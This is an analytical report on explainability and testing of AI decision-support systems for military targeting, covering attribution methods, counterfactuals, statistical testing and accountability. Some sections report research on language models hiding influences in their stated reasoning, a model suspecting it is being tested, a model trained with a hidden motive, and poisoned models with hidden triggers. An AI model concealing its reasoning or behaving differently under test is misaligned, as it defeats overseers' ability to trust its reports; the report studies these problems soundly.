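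This shortage matters more than an ordinary staffing problem. Paragraph 60 of JSP 936 relies on testing because explanation may be impossible, so an organisation without enough people to do or assess the tests has neither testing nor explanation to rely on. The UK Ministry of Defence nevertheless concludes, from statements by the organisations themselves, that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. It does not report how many systems officials approved, changed or refused, so readers cannot tell whether the process has ever stopped one.

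At their December 2025 meeting, the ethics advisers warned that AI might leave people fewer opportunities to influence a result, and urged the UK Ministry of Defence to establish ways for a human to disagree with the machine. Some argued that legal and ethical checks might gradually be adapted to the needs of the software, until human oversight became secondary. The advisers also wanted the ministry to examine software used well before a targeting decision, whose influence may go unnoticed later. One suggestion was to track the many small actions that AI had informed and how people had checked them. The ministry recorded the advice but did not commit to following it.

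Alex Blanchard of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, told the same meeting that a false output from a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts it as true and acts on it. Reducing the risk therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. An operator can disregard an output without a reason, but she needs some reason to think it wrong before she can challenge or correct it.

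## What explanation methods can show an operator

An explanation could give the operator a reason to doubt a label, but only if it accurately describes how the system chose that label. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what drove the output, and plausible when it sounds right to the person reading it. Suppose a model labels the truck hostile because it mistakes irrigation pipes for mortar tubes. "Tube-shaped objects in the truck bed" would be a faithful explanation, and an operator who knows the local farms could use it to catch the mistake. "The truck recently left a weapons depot" might convince her more, but it would be unfaithful if the model had no data about depots, and she would spend her few minutes checking the wrong thing.

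Most explanation methods are post-hoc, meaning that a separate program or the model itself produces the explanation after the output. *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022), a brief on explainable AI in the military, contrasts these with ante-hoc methods, which use models simple enough for people to follow directly. Nobody can tell just by reading a post-hoc explanation whether it is faithful to how the model produced the output. A common test is to change whatever the explanation credits with the output, run the model again and see whether the output changes.

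### Heat maps and feature attribution

A feature-attribution method gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. For an image, the operator sees a heat map, with bright colours over the pixels that counted most. If the system works from a list of facts about the truck, she sees a bar beside each fact showing its share.

Programs compute these shares in several ways. Some calculate how much the score for "hostile" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others cover one patch of the image at a time with a grey square and record how far the score falls. LIME, a popular method, makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights in that sum are displayed as bars or colours.

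A heat map shows which pixels are important, but not what the model identified them as. The truck bed would be highlighted whether the model had detected mortar tubes or misidentified pipes as mortar tubes, and an operator who already suspected the truck could easily take the highlighting as confirmation. The grey squares can also distort the result. They are unlike anything in the training images, so the score may fall because of the square itself rather than what it covers.

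Bars have a different weakness, which is that two systems with different rules can produce the same bars. Suppose one system gives a truck a score of 95 per cent if it has stopped at a weapons depot or sent a suspicious radio signal, and 10 per cent otherwise. A second system gives 95 per cent only if the truck has done both, and 10 per cent otherwise. A truck that has done both scores 95 per cent in either system. SHAP, another popular method, starts in effect from a truck that has done neither, adds the facts one at a time in every possible order, and averages what each fact contributes. In the first system, whichever fact is added first contributes all 85 points, while in the second, whichever is added last does. Each fact therefore averages 42.5 points in both systems, and the operator sees the same two equal bars.

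If she now recognises the signal as an ambulance service's, she needs to know what the score would be without it. In the first system it would still be 95 per cent, and in the second it would drop to 10 per cent. The bars are correct by SHAP's definition, but they do not show her that score.

Attribution is more useful to someone who can look at many cases. Mohan recalls a system that recognised horses by the watermarks and copyright tags that its horse pictures shared. One heat map with a bright corner might look like a fluke, but an engineer who found the same bright corner in a hundred would know that the model had learned a shortcut. Engineers can also build such checks into the system. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides on a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes software that compares the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the model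 acquired in training. The software raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on a test of similar-looking aircraft.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the output, such as "without the radio signal, the score would have been 10 per cent". A program finds it by searching for the smallest change that moves the score across the alert threshold. This would distinguish the two systems in the example, because removing the signal is enough to cancel the alert in the second, while in the first the program would have to remove both the signal and the depot visit. Anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by rerunning the model with the change.

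Deciding which changes to consider is difficult. In an image, the smallest change that flips a label may be a faint speckle that no human would notice, so the operator learns nothing about trucks from it. Developers can restrict the search to changes people understand, such as removing an object from the truck bed. But the display can then show only causes the developers chose in advance, so if the model actually relied on a blur in the picture, the operator will not see that.

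Researchers have begun to find and test counterfactuals for language models automatically. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemma model was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers a short piece of code could produce. When an investigating AI renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, which showed that the names had misled the model. Such an investigation involves 5 to 15 experiments and costs about one or two dollars.

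That takes few resources for an inquiry into a strike, but somebody still has to think of the right change to try. The investigating AI writes explanations based on the measured effect of each edit. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and they trust the measured effects more.

### Similar training examples

Another kind of display shows the operator the training images that the model treats as most similar to hers, with their labels. The program usually finds them by picking the images whose numbers in one of the network's later layers are closest to those for her image. If these images all show pickups with guns mounted on the back and the truck in hers has no gun, she can see at a glance a specific reason to doubt the model's label. But the model may have grouped the images by something she doesn't notice, such as the camera or the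 light, and she would naturally assume that it grouped them by the trucks.

Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tried this approach on chest scans as part of DARPA's programme. They chose the examples to teach radiologists how the algorithm diagnosed a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. According to Turek, the radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm than at predicting the condition. A doctor who can predict the algorithm's answer has some idea of where it will go wrong, but still needs to know whether the patient's lung has collapsed.

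Explaining an AI's output with examples does not clearly improve decisions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared examples, feature-based explanations, both together and no explanation, using an AI that was right 58 per cent of the time. People working with the AI did better than the AI alone in all four conditions. They beat it by between 1.6 and 12.4 points with examples, and by between 4.5 and 12.7 points with no explanation. More able participants improved on their own first answers only when they saw no explanation, though that result was borderline.

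### Models simple enough to read

Developers can avoid the problem of faithfulness by using a model that people can read, because the model is then its own explanation. A score sheet might give a vehicle 6 points for a mounted weapon, 4 for a stop at a depot and 3 for a suspicious radio signal, and raise an alert at 7. The truck scores 7 for its depot stop and its signal. If the operator recognises the signal as an ambulance's, she can subtract 3 and see that the remaining 4 points are too few for an alert.

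A force has to measure, for each task, how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model. The usual objection to such models is that they perform worse. Mohan calls this trade-off a cardinal problem of the field, and DARPA designed its programme around it. But the chart of the trade-off in Turek's slides is marked "notional", and the aircraft test shows that work on explanation can make a system slightly more accurate.

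Video footage is harder because nobody can write a short rule that goes from pixels to "mounted weapon". A neural network would have to fill in that line of the score sheet, so some of the opacity would remain. The operator would still be better off, because she can look at the truck and check whether it has a gun on the back, which she cannot do for a label like "hostile".

### The written reasoning of language models

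Language models can produce the most readable and plausible explanations. Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in a question, such as that the user favours answer B. If the model answers B with the hint and something else without it, the hint influenced the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged its influence between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Young set out to extend earlier tests by Chen and colleagues, which had found acknowledgment rates of 25 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. These rates are approximate, as Young reports that three ways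 of classifying the same answers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Models acknowledged hints about what the user wanted to hear only 53.9 per cent of the time, one of the lower rates for any category of hint. This matters particularly for a targeting cell because an operator who types "Is this the truck from the depot?" has given the model such a hint, and the model may then present her own suspicion as an independent finding.

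Reasoning models write a long working text before their answer, but an operator's display may show only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. In 55.4 per cent of cases, the working text mentioned the hint but the answer did not, and in another 11.8 per cent neither did. An operator who saw only the answers would have missed the influence about two-thirds of the time. Showing her the working text would help if she had time to read it, but perhaps less than these figures suggest, because the study counted keywords, and the text can mention a hint without showing that the model followed it.

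Models that interpret images seem to have more trouble reporting visual influences than written ones. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found that such models rarely mention subtle biases in a picture, even when developers have trained them to reason. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on 50 scenes in which it had correctly identified the colour of a polygon. With marks added to the images to endorse a wrong colour, the model chose the wrong colour 44 times, and in 40 of those it never mentioned the marks. Military images often carry boxes and circles from earlier analysis, so models that interpret them could plausibly fail in a similar way.

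The researchers then added a misleading sentence to the question. The model now named at least one of the false cues in 43 of its 49 wrong answers. Its explanations disclosed the cues more often than before, but its answers were less accurate. In a separate comparison, they asked it to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues before answering. It still gave the wrong answer in 39 of 40 scenes, and it acknowledged a cue in all 39. The models tested were small and the results varied between them, but the tests show that a model can disclose a misleading cue and still give the wrong answer.

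A model's written reasoning is more dependable for some tasks than others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, as with a long calculation. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. This probably happens when a model labels a truck from a single frame, because it can do that without writing anything down.

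An operator could not tell from even a perfectly faithful explanation whether the label was right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across models and datasets. The irrigation pipes illustrate why, since an explanation can accurately state that the model detected tubes even when the model has misidentified them.

A written explanation that doesn't reflect how the model chose its label can still be useful if it makes claims someone can check. If it says the truck took tubes from a depot on Tuesday, an analyst can look at Tuesday's footage. If the footage confirms the visit, it is evidence about the truck, whether or not it influenced the label. The explanation can still mislead by being selective, because a model asked to justify "hostile" may list three true facts that suggest guilt and leave out the school run.

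### What researchers can read inside large models

Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on the model's own account by studying its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks an activation into a few patterns from a learned dictionary. A person or another model then names each pattern by looking at the inputs that trigger it most strongly. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes, a name that works well may fail when the data change.

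*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presents a method that gives its results in ordinary English. One copy of a model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation's numbers from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers come close to the originals, on the theory that a text that preserves the information must describe it well.

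The method has recovered things that models did not write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method showed Claude planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit" before writing the word. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the texts showed signs that the model suspected a test in 16 per cent of cases, though it never wrote this openly. Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the method and less than 3 per cent without it.

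These are considerable advances for engineers, but a success rate of 15 per cent is far too low for an operator. The texts also sometimes contain invented details. Anthropic looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and tries to confirm what it finds by other methods. An operator assessing a single truck has only one claim about it, so he or she cannot look for recurring themes.

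The operator most needs to know what caused the label, and the tools have done poorly at showing this. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a record of a model's behaviour and asked whether a certain change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. The agent predicted no better with access to natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders or a third tool that answers questions about activations. The natural language autoencoders' texts usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but in cases where the feature mattered, they included a statement that it caused the behaviour only 0.6 per cent of the time. In the truck example, such a tool might show that the model had detected a weapon without showing that the weapon led to the label "hostile".

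Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar limit. They marked the right option with a black square in 30 questions and a wrong option in the thirty-first, then used the tool to judge whether the square had caused a wrong answer. Improvements that helped with most other tasks did not help with this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, reading activations better will not replace changing the input and running the model again.

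### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

DARPA wanted explanations for the people who use AI systems as well as the people who build them. Its programme ran from 2017 to 2021, and Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) listed questions a user should be able to answer, including "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?" The research teams tested their methods on about 12,700 people, including some 1,900 whom researchers supervised. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes one team's experiment, in which people played a version of the strategy game StarCraft II alone, then with an AI helper, then with a helper that explained its actions. The players could choose when to use the AI, so they had good reason to learn its weaknesses.

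Turek's slides give the programme's main lessons. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, explanations helped only when the task was hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. The slides also state that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong. That would be the most valuable finding for an operator, but the slides give no figures for it, and the best-known experiment of the period found nearly the opposite.

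Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in earlier studies had usually been much more accurate than the people using it, so anything that increased people's agreement with it looked like an improvement. They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Across the project, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short argument.

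On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88 per cent. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by a human expert did no better. When the AI was unsure, one version of the display also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

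The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, an explanation of its answer improved accuracy by 5 per cent. Most people could spot its mistakes on those reviews without help. This may partly reconcile Bansal and colleagues' findings with DARPA's lesson, since an explanation can expose an error to someone who is able to recognise it.

Newer studies mostly confirm that explanations increase agreement with the AI. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Participants saw what the AI had concluded from each source, a written explanation, both, or neither. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not its two sources agreed. People followed its advice more often when they could see that the sources agreed, whether the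 advice was right or wrong, but seeing a conflict did not change their behaviour. Written explanations raised accuracy by making people follow the AI more, not by helping them reject its mistakes.

The participants had reason to trust agreement between two sources, since it is usually a good sign and they could not have known that the researchers had made it uninformative. Ignoring a visible conflict is harder to defend. An operator of a system like Maven who saw "image: hostile, radio: no match" would have the kind of warning that the participants failed to use. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate results only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for reliability.

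Encouraging people to agree with an AI improves decisions when the AI is right three times in four, but in the earlier worked example only 95 of 293 alerts were true. If explanations led an operator to accept an extra 10 per cent of all alerts, she would accept about 10 more hostile vehicles and 20 more harmless ones. The same display could therefore improve decisions near the front line but worsen them on a farm road.

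User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an explanation works. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used an assistant that taught chess and concluded that most explanations please users regardless of quality or correctness. A ministry that asked operators whether they liked the explanations would learn little about whether the explanations helped them catch errors.

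Giving people the underlying evidence may work better than giving them an argument. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the evidence tended to report relying on the AI less, while people who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. The effects were small, and people who already trusted the AI may have been more inclined to read its explanations. Some participants, however, treated faulty logic in an explanation as a sign that the answer was unreliable. Mishra and colleagues likewise cite research in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular.

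None of these recent experiments involved soldiers choosing targets. The nearest evidence comes from the Israeli study described earlier, in which more detailed information closed the gap in approval between strikes recommended by the system and those recommended by human officers. This result shows that detail can make soldiers more willing to approve strikes, but not that it helps them tell good recommendations from bad ones.

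### What each method is good for

People want explanations for four purposes, and the methods differ in how well they serve them.

| Method | Matching trust to the case | Catching an error in time | Justifying the strike | Investigating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps and attribution bars | Weak; they easily confirm what the operator expects | Sometimes, if the bright area is not on the truck | Little | Good for finding shortcuts across many images |
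| Counterfactuals | Fair, if they use changes she understands | Good, if she knows that the decisive fact is wrong | Little; they describe the model | Strong, if investigators can rerun the model |
| Similar training examples | Fair; a poor match suggests caution | Good for visible differences | Little | Useful for finding wrong labels and gaps in the data |
| Readable models | Strong | Strong, if she can check the entries | Strong, once someone has verified the entries | Strong |
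| Written reasoning | Weak; it is fluent even when unfaithful | Only through claims she can check | Only through claims someone has checked | Weak; a source of ideas to test |
| Readings of activations | Not yet usable | Too slow and uncertain | None | Promising for engineers, with confirmation |

Time pressure further limits which explanations an operator can use. In the Australian scenario described earlier, the commander has ninety seconds and the legal officer thirty. That is enough time to read a score sheet, glance at a few similar images or check one decisive fact, but not to compare several heat maps or work through pages of a model's reasoning. Two studies from the National Intelligence University (2023) found that people performed better when they could set how much explanation they saw. Such a control would at least let an experienced operator turn off what she finds distracting.

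A display designed for a ninety-second review would probably contain very little. It might show the fact that most affected the label, the score without that fact, and a link to the footage or intercept behind it. In Carroll's ambulance example, that would be enough for her to stop the process. If she did not recognise the signal, she would know from the explanation what to ask the signals analyst, but she still could not judge the label herself.

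Engineers can use these methods under far better conditions than operators can. They can run thousands of images, compare versions, and repeat an experiment until they understand the result. DARPA's researchers used explanation tools to find models that someone had poisoned, meaning trained to fail when a hidden trigger appears. Turek reports that a person with such a tool did better than the automated detectors of 2020. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explainability matters mainly to designers and troubleshooters.

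Investigators also have time to test a detector, but they need the original footage and the exact version of the software that was running. With both, those looking into the Barisha strike could cover parts of the video frame, or replace the vehicle with another, and rerun the detector to learn what had triggered it. If the force had kept only a log of the detection, or had overwritten the model with a newer one, the investigators could explain how the current software behaves but not why the earlier version picked out Barakat's vehicle.

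## What testing can establish about a system nobody can explain

If explanations seldom help an operator in time, a ministry can rely on measured performance instead, as in JSP 936. If a model has labelled thousands of vehicles correctly, that is some evidence that it works, even if nobody knows how. But opacity also makes testing harder. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists opacity, unpredictable outputs and sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons why traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

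### How a force tests a model

Testing means running a system and recording what it does, and evaluation means working out what the results imply for a mission. Engineers also verify a system by checking it against its specification and validate it by checking that it does the job its users need. A model could meet a specification to detect 95 per cent of trucks in daylight and still fail validation because the unit that ordered it works at night.

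Officials then approve the system for a stated use. For the truck model, the approval might cover version 14, one type of camera, daylight, dry ground and heights between 2,000 and 4,000 metres. The test results are a much weaker guide to how the model will perform outside those conditions.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how US forces should test AI-enabled systems in realistic conditions. Developers train the model on one set of data and tune it on a second. They share a third set with the testers so that both groups measure the same thing. The testers keep a fourth set secret from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the model until it passed. This set includes some examples unlike those in the training data. Besides accuracy, testers measure recall (the share of hostile vehicles that the model detects) and precision (the share of its alerts that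 are correct). Precision was only 32 per cent in the earlier worked example.

They also test the model together with its sensors and operators. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested the Maven Smart System in exercises that progressed from basic simulations to units firing live rounds at practice targets. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has acknowledged that dedicated operational tests alone cannot deal with the complexity of AI models, and wants test planning to begin at the start of a programme.

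Scoring any of these tests requires someone to know the right answers. Katrina Manson told The Wire China that Maven's first labellers, volunteers from the armed services, were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. Better labellers can solve that problem for tanks, but even a careful labeller who marks someone as "hostile" is recording a judgment about a stranger. A model that scored 98 per cent would have agreed with the labellers 98 per cent of the time, and some of those labels could be wrong.

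### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p, testers ask which failure rate would still produce a clean run 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the force uses the system 10,000 times, it could expect up to about ten failures. The true rate may be much lower, but testers cannot show that from 3,000 trials. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

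Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate how likely a program that has not yet failed is to keep working, for someone with no earlier knowledge of it. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of a further t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. The last column of the table applies their formula to trials instead of hours.

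| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate (95% confidence) | Expected failures in 10,000 uses at that bound | Chance of no failure in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 23% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 75% |

A force can reach 10,000 uses quickly. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That figure covers every target the platform helped with, not only those an AI model found. But if a model nominated 1,000 targets a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about one wrong target a day.

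Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, because frequent faults show up early and the rare ones that remain take much longer to find. In one command-and-control program that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th.

### When conditions change

The calculation applies only if the later uses resemble the trials. Maven's early algorithms were trained mostly on drone footage of the Middle East. Manson told The Wire China that when US forces tried them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow, or distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets. Detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent, and began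 to recover only after suppliers retrained the algorithms on new images. Retraining took time, which a force may not have in the first days of a war.

A model may also give no sign that its performance has collapsed. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) describes an experimental program that performed well when it looked for a single missile from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 per cent. This is a general's brief account of one experiment, but it shows why operators cannot rely on a confidence score to reveal that conditions have changed.

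Testers could have guessed that snow would cause trouble, but it is harder to find the conditions that nobody would think of. As the Department of Defense explains in its guidebook, an aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly with height and speed, and engineers know from physics to expect abrupt changes near the speed of sound. Testers can therefore try a few combinations of height and speed and estimate what happens in between. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where the abrupt changes will occur, and performance can be poor at scattered points throughout the range of conditions, so estimating between test points makes the system look more predictable than it is.

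Testing every combination of conditions is rarely practical. Five conditions, such as light, weather, height, terrain and camera, with four settings each, give 1,024 combinations. At 3,000 clean trials per combination, testers would need more than three million trials. Mathematical proof can rule out some kinds of failure without so many trials, but *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) notes that such methods are difficult to apply to machine learning.

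### Clustered errors, enemies and updates

Trials may also be less independent than they look. Suppose 3,000 test images come from 30 drone flights, and the model tends to get all the images from a flight right or all of them wrong. The testers then have closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 per cent to about 10 per cent. Failures in service would cluster too, so a force might see none for months and then a dozen on the first day of snow.

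Adding a second model improves reliability less than multiplying the two error rates suggests. If two models each miss one vehicle in a hundred and their errors are independent, both will miss the same vehicle only once in 10,000. But Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and combining the programs improved reliability much less than it would have if their errors had been independent. One reason is that inputs that are difficult for one program are often difficult for another.

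In war, an enemy also looks for the model's weaknesses. Suppose the model misses any truck with a certain pattern of mud on its roof, and one truck in 10,000 has that pattern by chance. The weakness hardly affects the test score, but an enemy who finds it can paint the pattern on every truck. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires tests against evasion, in which someone tries to fool the model, and against poisoned data. Testers can also imitate an enemy's search by using each result to choose the next input. If they find nothing, they have shown only that their own search failed. Manson attributes Maven's lost accuracy to terrain, weather and battle damage, so deliberate deception may reduce accuracy more than those conditions did.

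Test results apply only to the version tested, so each update reopens the question of how reliable the system is. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and they see no way to become confident in the repair except another long run without failure. A supplier that released a new version every month would need 36,000 failure-free trials a year to keep supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 by testing alone. In practice, testers usually repeat a smaller set of tests and check whether anything has become worse. The Department of Defense manual requires officials to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service.

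A force cannot simply leave a model unchanged after testing, since Maven's performance recovered in Ukraine only because suppliers changed it. The more often a force adapts a model to the war it is fighting, the less earlier tests show about the version in use.

Some language models show signs of recognising tests, as Claude did in the Anthropic research described earlier. This weakens the inference from test results to behaviour in use, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. The manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI, but the department planned to update it once test methods had matured.

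### What a commander learns from test results

When test conditions match those in the field, the results give a commander a known level of risk, which he can use to decide, for example, how many analysts should check the model's alerts. An opaque model that makes fewer mistakes than the analysts it replaces could also save lives. To show that a model makes fewer mistakes, testers need to know how often the analysts are wrong, and Manson says Maven's team had no such baseline.

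An overall error rate gives the operator no reason to doubt one alert more than another, because, as in the earlier worked example, the same rate applies to every alert. More detailed test results can partly solve this. If testers measured performance in snow separately and found that the model was right only 30 per cent of the time, an operator looking at a snowy road has good reason to doubt the label. However, this works only for conditions that testers thought to measure and that she can recognise. It would not help her with a model that mistakes irrigation pipes for mortar tubes unless somebody had tested it on pipes.

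Testers need some explanation of a system's decisions to apply their results beyond the conditions they tested. The Department of Defense states in its guidebook that such extrapolation depends on whether the system made its decisions for the right reasons, not only on whether the outcomes were acceptable. Two models could pass the same test, one by recognising tanks from their shape and the other from their tracks in the sand. The first will probably cope with a new desert, while the second may fail on a road. The department therefore recommends instruments that record what happens inside the model.

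The main weakness in the claim that performance can replace explanation is that a force that gives up on explanation can still measure reliability, but has little basis for expecting the same reliability in conditions unlike the test. Engineers can look for explanations of the model's outputs before it enters service, without the operator's time limit, but they may still struggle. *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (Lindelauf and Meerveld, 2025) reports that explanations of object-detection models often become less dependable when the data change, which is when engineers would most want them.

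### Medicines and older weapons

Defenders of measured performance can reply that people accept medicines on the same kind of evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. If 1,500 people take a new drug in a trial and none has a certain serious reaction, the calculation above puts the risk below 1 in 500. A regulator can approve the drug without knowing how it works.

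This is a good answer to the claim that an unexplained system can never be acceptable, but targeting differs from medicine. A tablet taken next year will have the same composition as the one in the trial, and many illnesses do not change in response to treatment. When they do, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, doctors often check whether the drug works on the patient's infection. Doctors also see patients again and can stop a treatment that is going badly, whereas an operator may never learn who was in the truck.

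A patient who takes a drug usually hopes to benefit from it and can refuse it. If a drug helps eight patients in ten and does the other two little harm, a doctor can reasonably offer it to all ten. A commander could not use the same reasoning to defend striking ten trucks when two are harmless, because the drivers of those two gain nothing from the other eight strikes.

Older weapons are a closer comparison, though forces have sometimes accepted them too easily. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* describes the deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat and the failure of the Sergeant York air-defence system. After years of such failures, Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to assess weapons independently.

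When older weapons deserved trust, engineers usually had more evidence than a series of successful firings. Littlewood and Strigini write that designers in conventional engineering can make a part stronger than necessary, test it under more stress than it will meet in service, and change little from one proven design to the next. A missile casing that survives twice the expected pressure will almost certainly survive the normal pressure. Nobody knows of a similar measure of stress for a neural network, and a model that works in thick fog may still fail in light rain. The same number of successes therefore supports a broader claim about the casing than about the model, because engineers understand why the casing holds.

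Littlewood and Strigini were writing about ordinary software, which is also hard to validate. Armed forces have used it for decades despite this difficulty, but engineers can usually trace and correct its faults more easily than those of an opaque model.

### Getting test evidence from suppliers

Suppliers hold much of the evidence that testers need, and may regard it as their intellectual property. The Department of Defense manual requires the officials who run each programme to make sure that testers can see the training data and the model's technical specifications. It also directs testers to help write contracts that give them access to the trained model and the developers' training methods.

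Such access costs money, but it can reduce the amount of testing officials have to pay for. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests asking for bids with different levels of data sharing. Officials can then compare the extra price of a bid that opens the supplier's training records with the cost of the additional tests they would otherwise need. Lindelauf and Meerveld propose that suppliers let trusted governments audit their systems under strict contracts while keeping them closed to the general market.

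A contract can also require the supplier to prove its claims. Goussac and Boulanin want states to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test procedures, and to keep the ability to check suppliers' claims themselves. Officials can conclude little from a claim of 98 per cent accuracy until they know which version of the system the supplier tested, on which vehicles and where.

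The United States has recently reduced that capacity. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered cuts at DOT&E, which lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The cuts affected the testing of weapons in general, not only those with AI. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that by February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes for new weapons.

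## Whether human responsibility can stand in for explanation

Test results can tell an officer how often a system fails in given conditions, but someone still has to decide whether to rely on it for a particular truck. Defence policies leave that decision to a person, who must then answer for it. Some people conclude that nobody needs to explain the system's output. The reasoning behind this view, the substitution argument, runs roughly as follows:

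1. Machines do not act, in the sense that matters for blame. They only carry out processes that people designed and started.
2. People decide whether to use a system and how far to rely on its outputs.
3. People can judge whether relying on it is reasonable, using test results, experience and other evidence, without knowing why it produced a particular output.
4. Someone who chose to rely on a system, and could judge whether that was reasonable, can answer for the result.
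5. A person can therefore answer for the result even if nobody can explain the output.

This conclusion does not show that armed forces can do without explanations, because having someone who answers for the result is not the only reason people want them. Explanations also help people judge how far to trust a system, catch its errors, justify a strike and investigate it afterwards.

The first step, ruling out the machine as the responsible party, is the least disputed, but it does not show which human is responsible, or whether any human is. Most of the disagreement is about the third step.

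### Explanations for engineers

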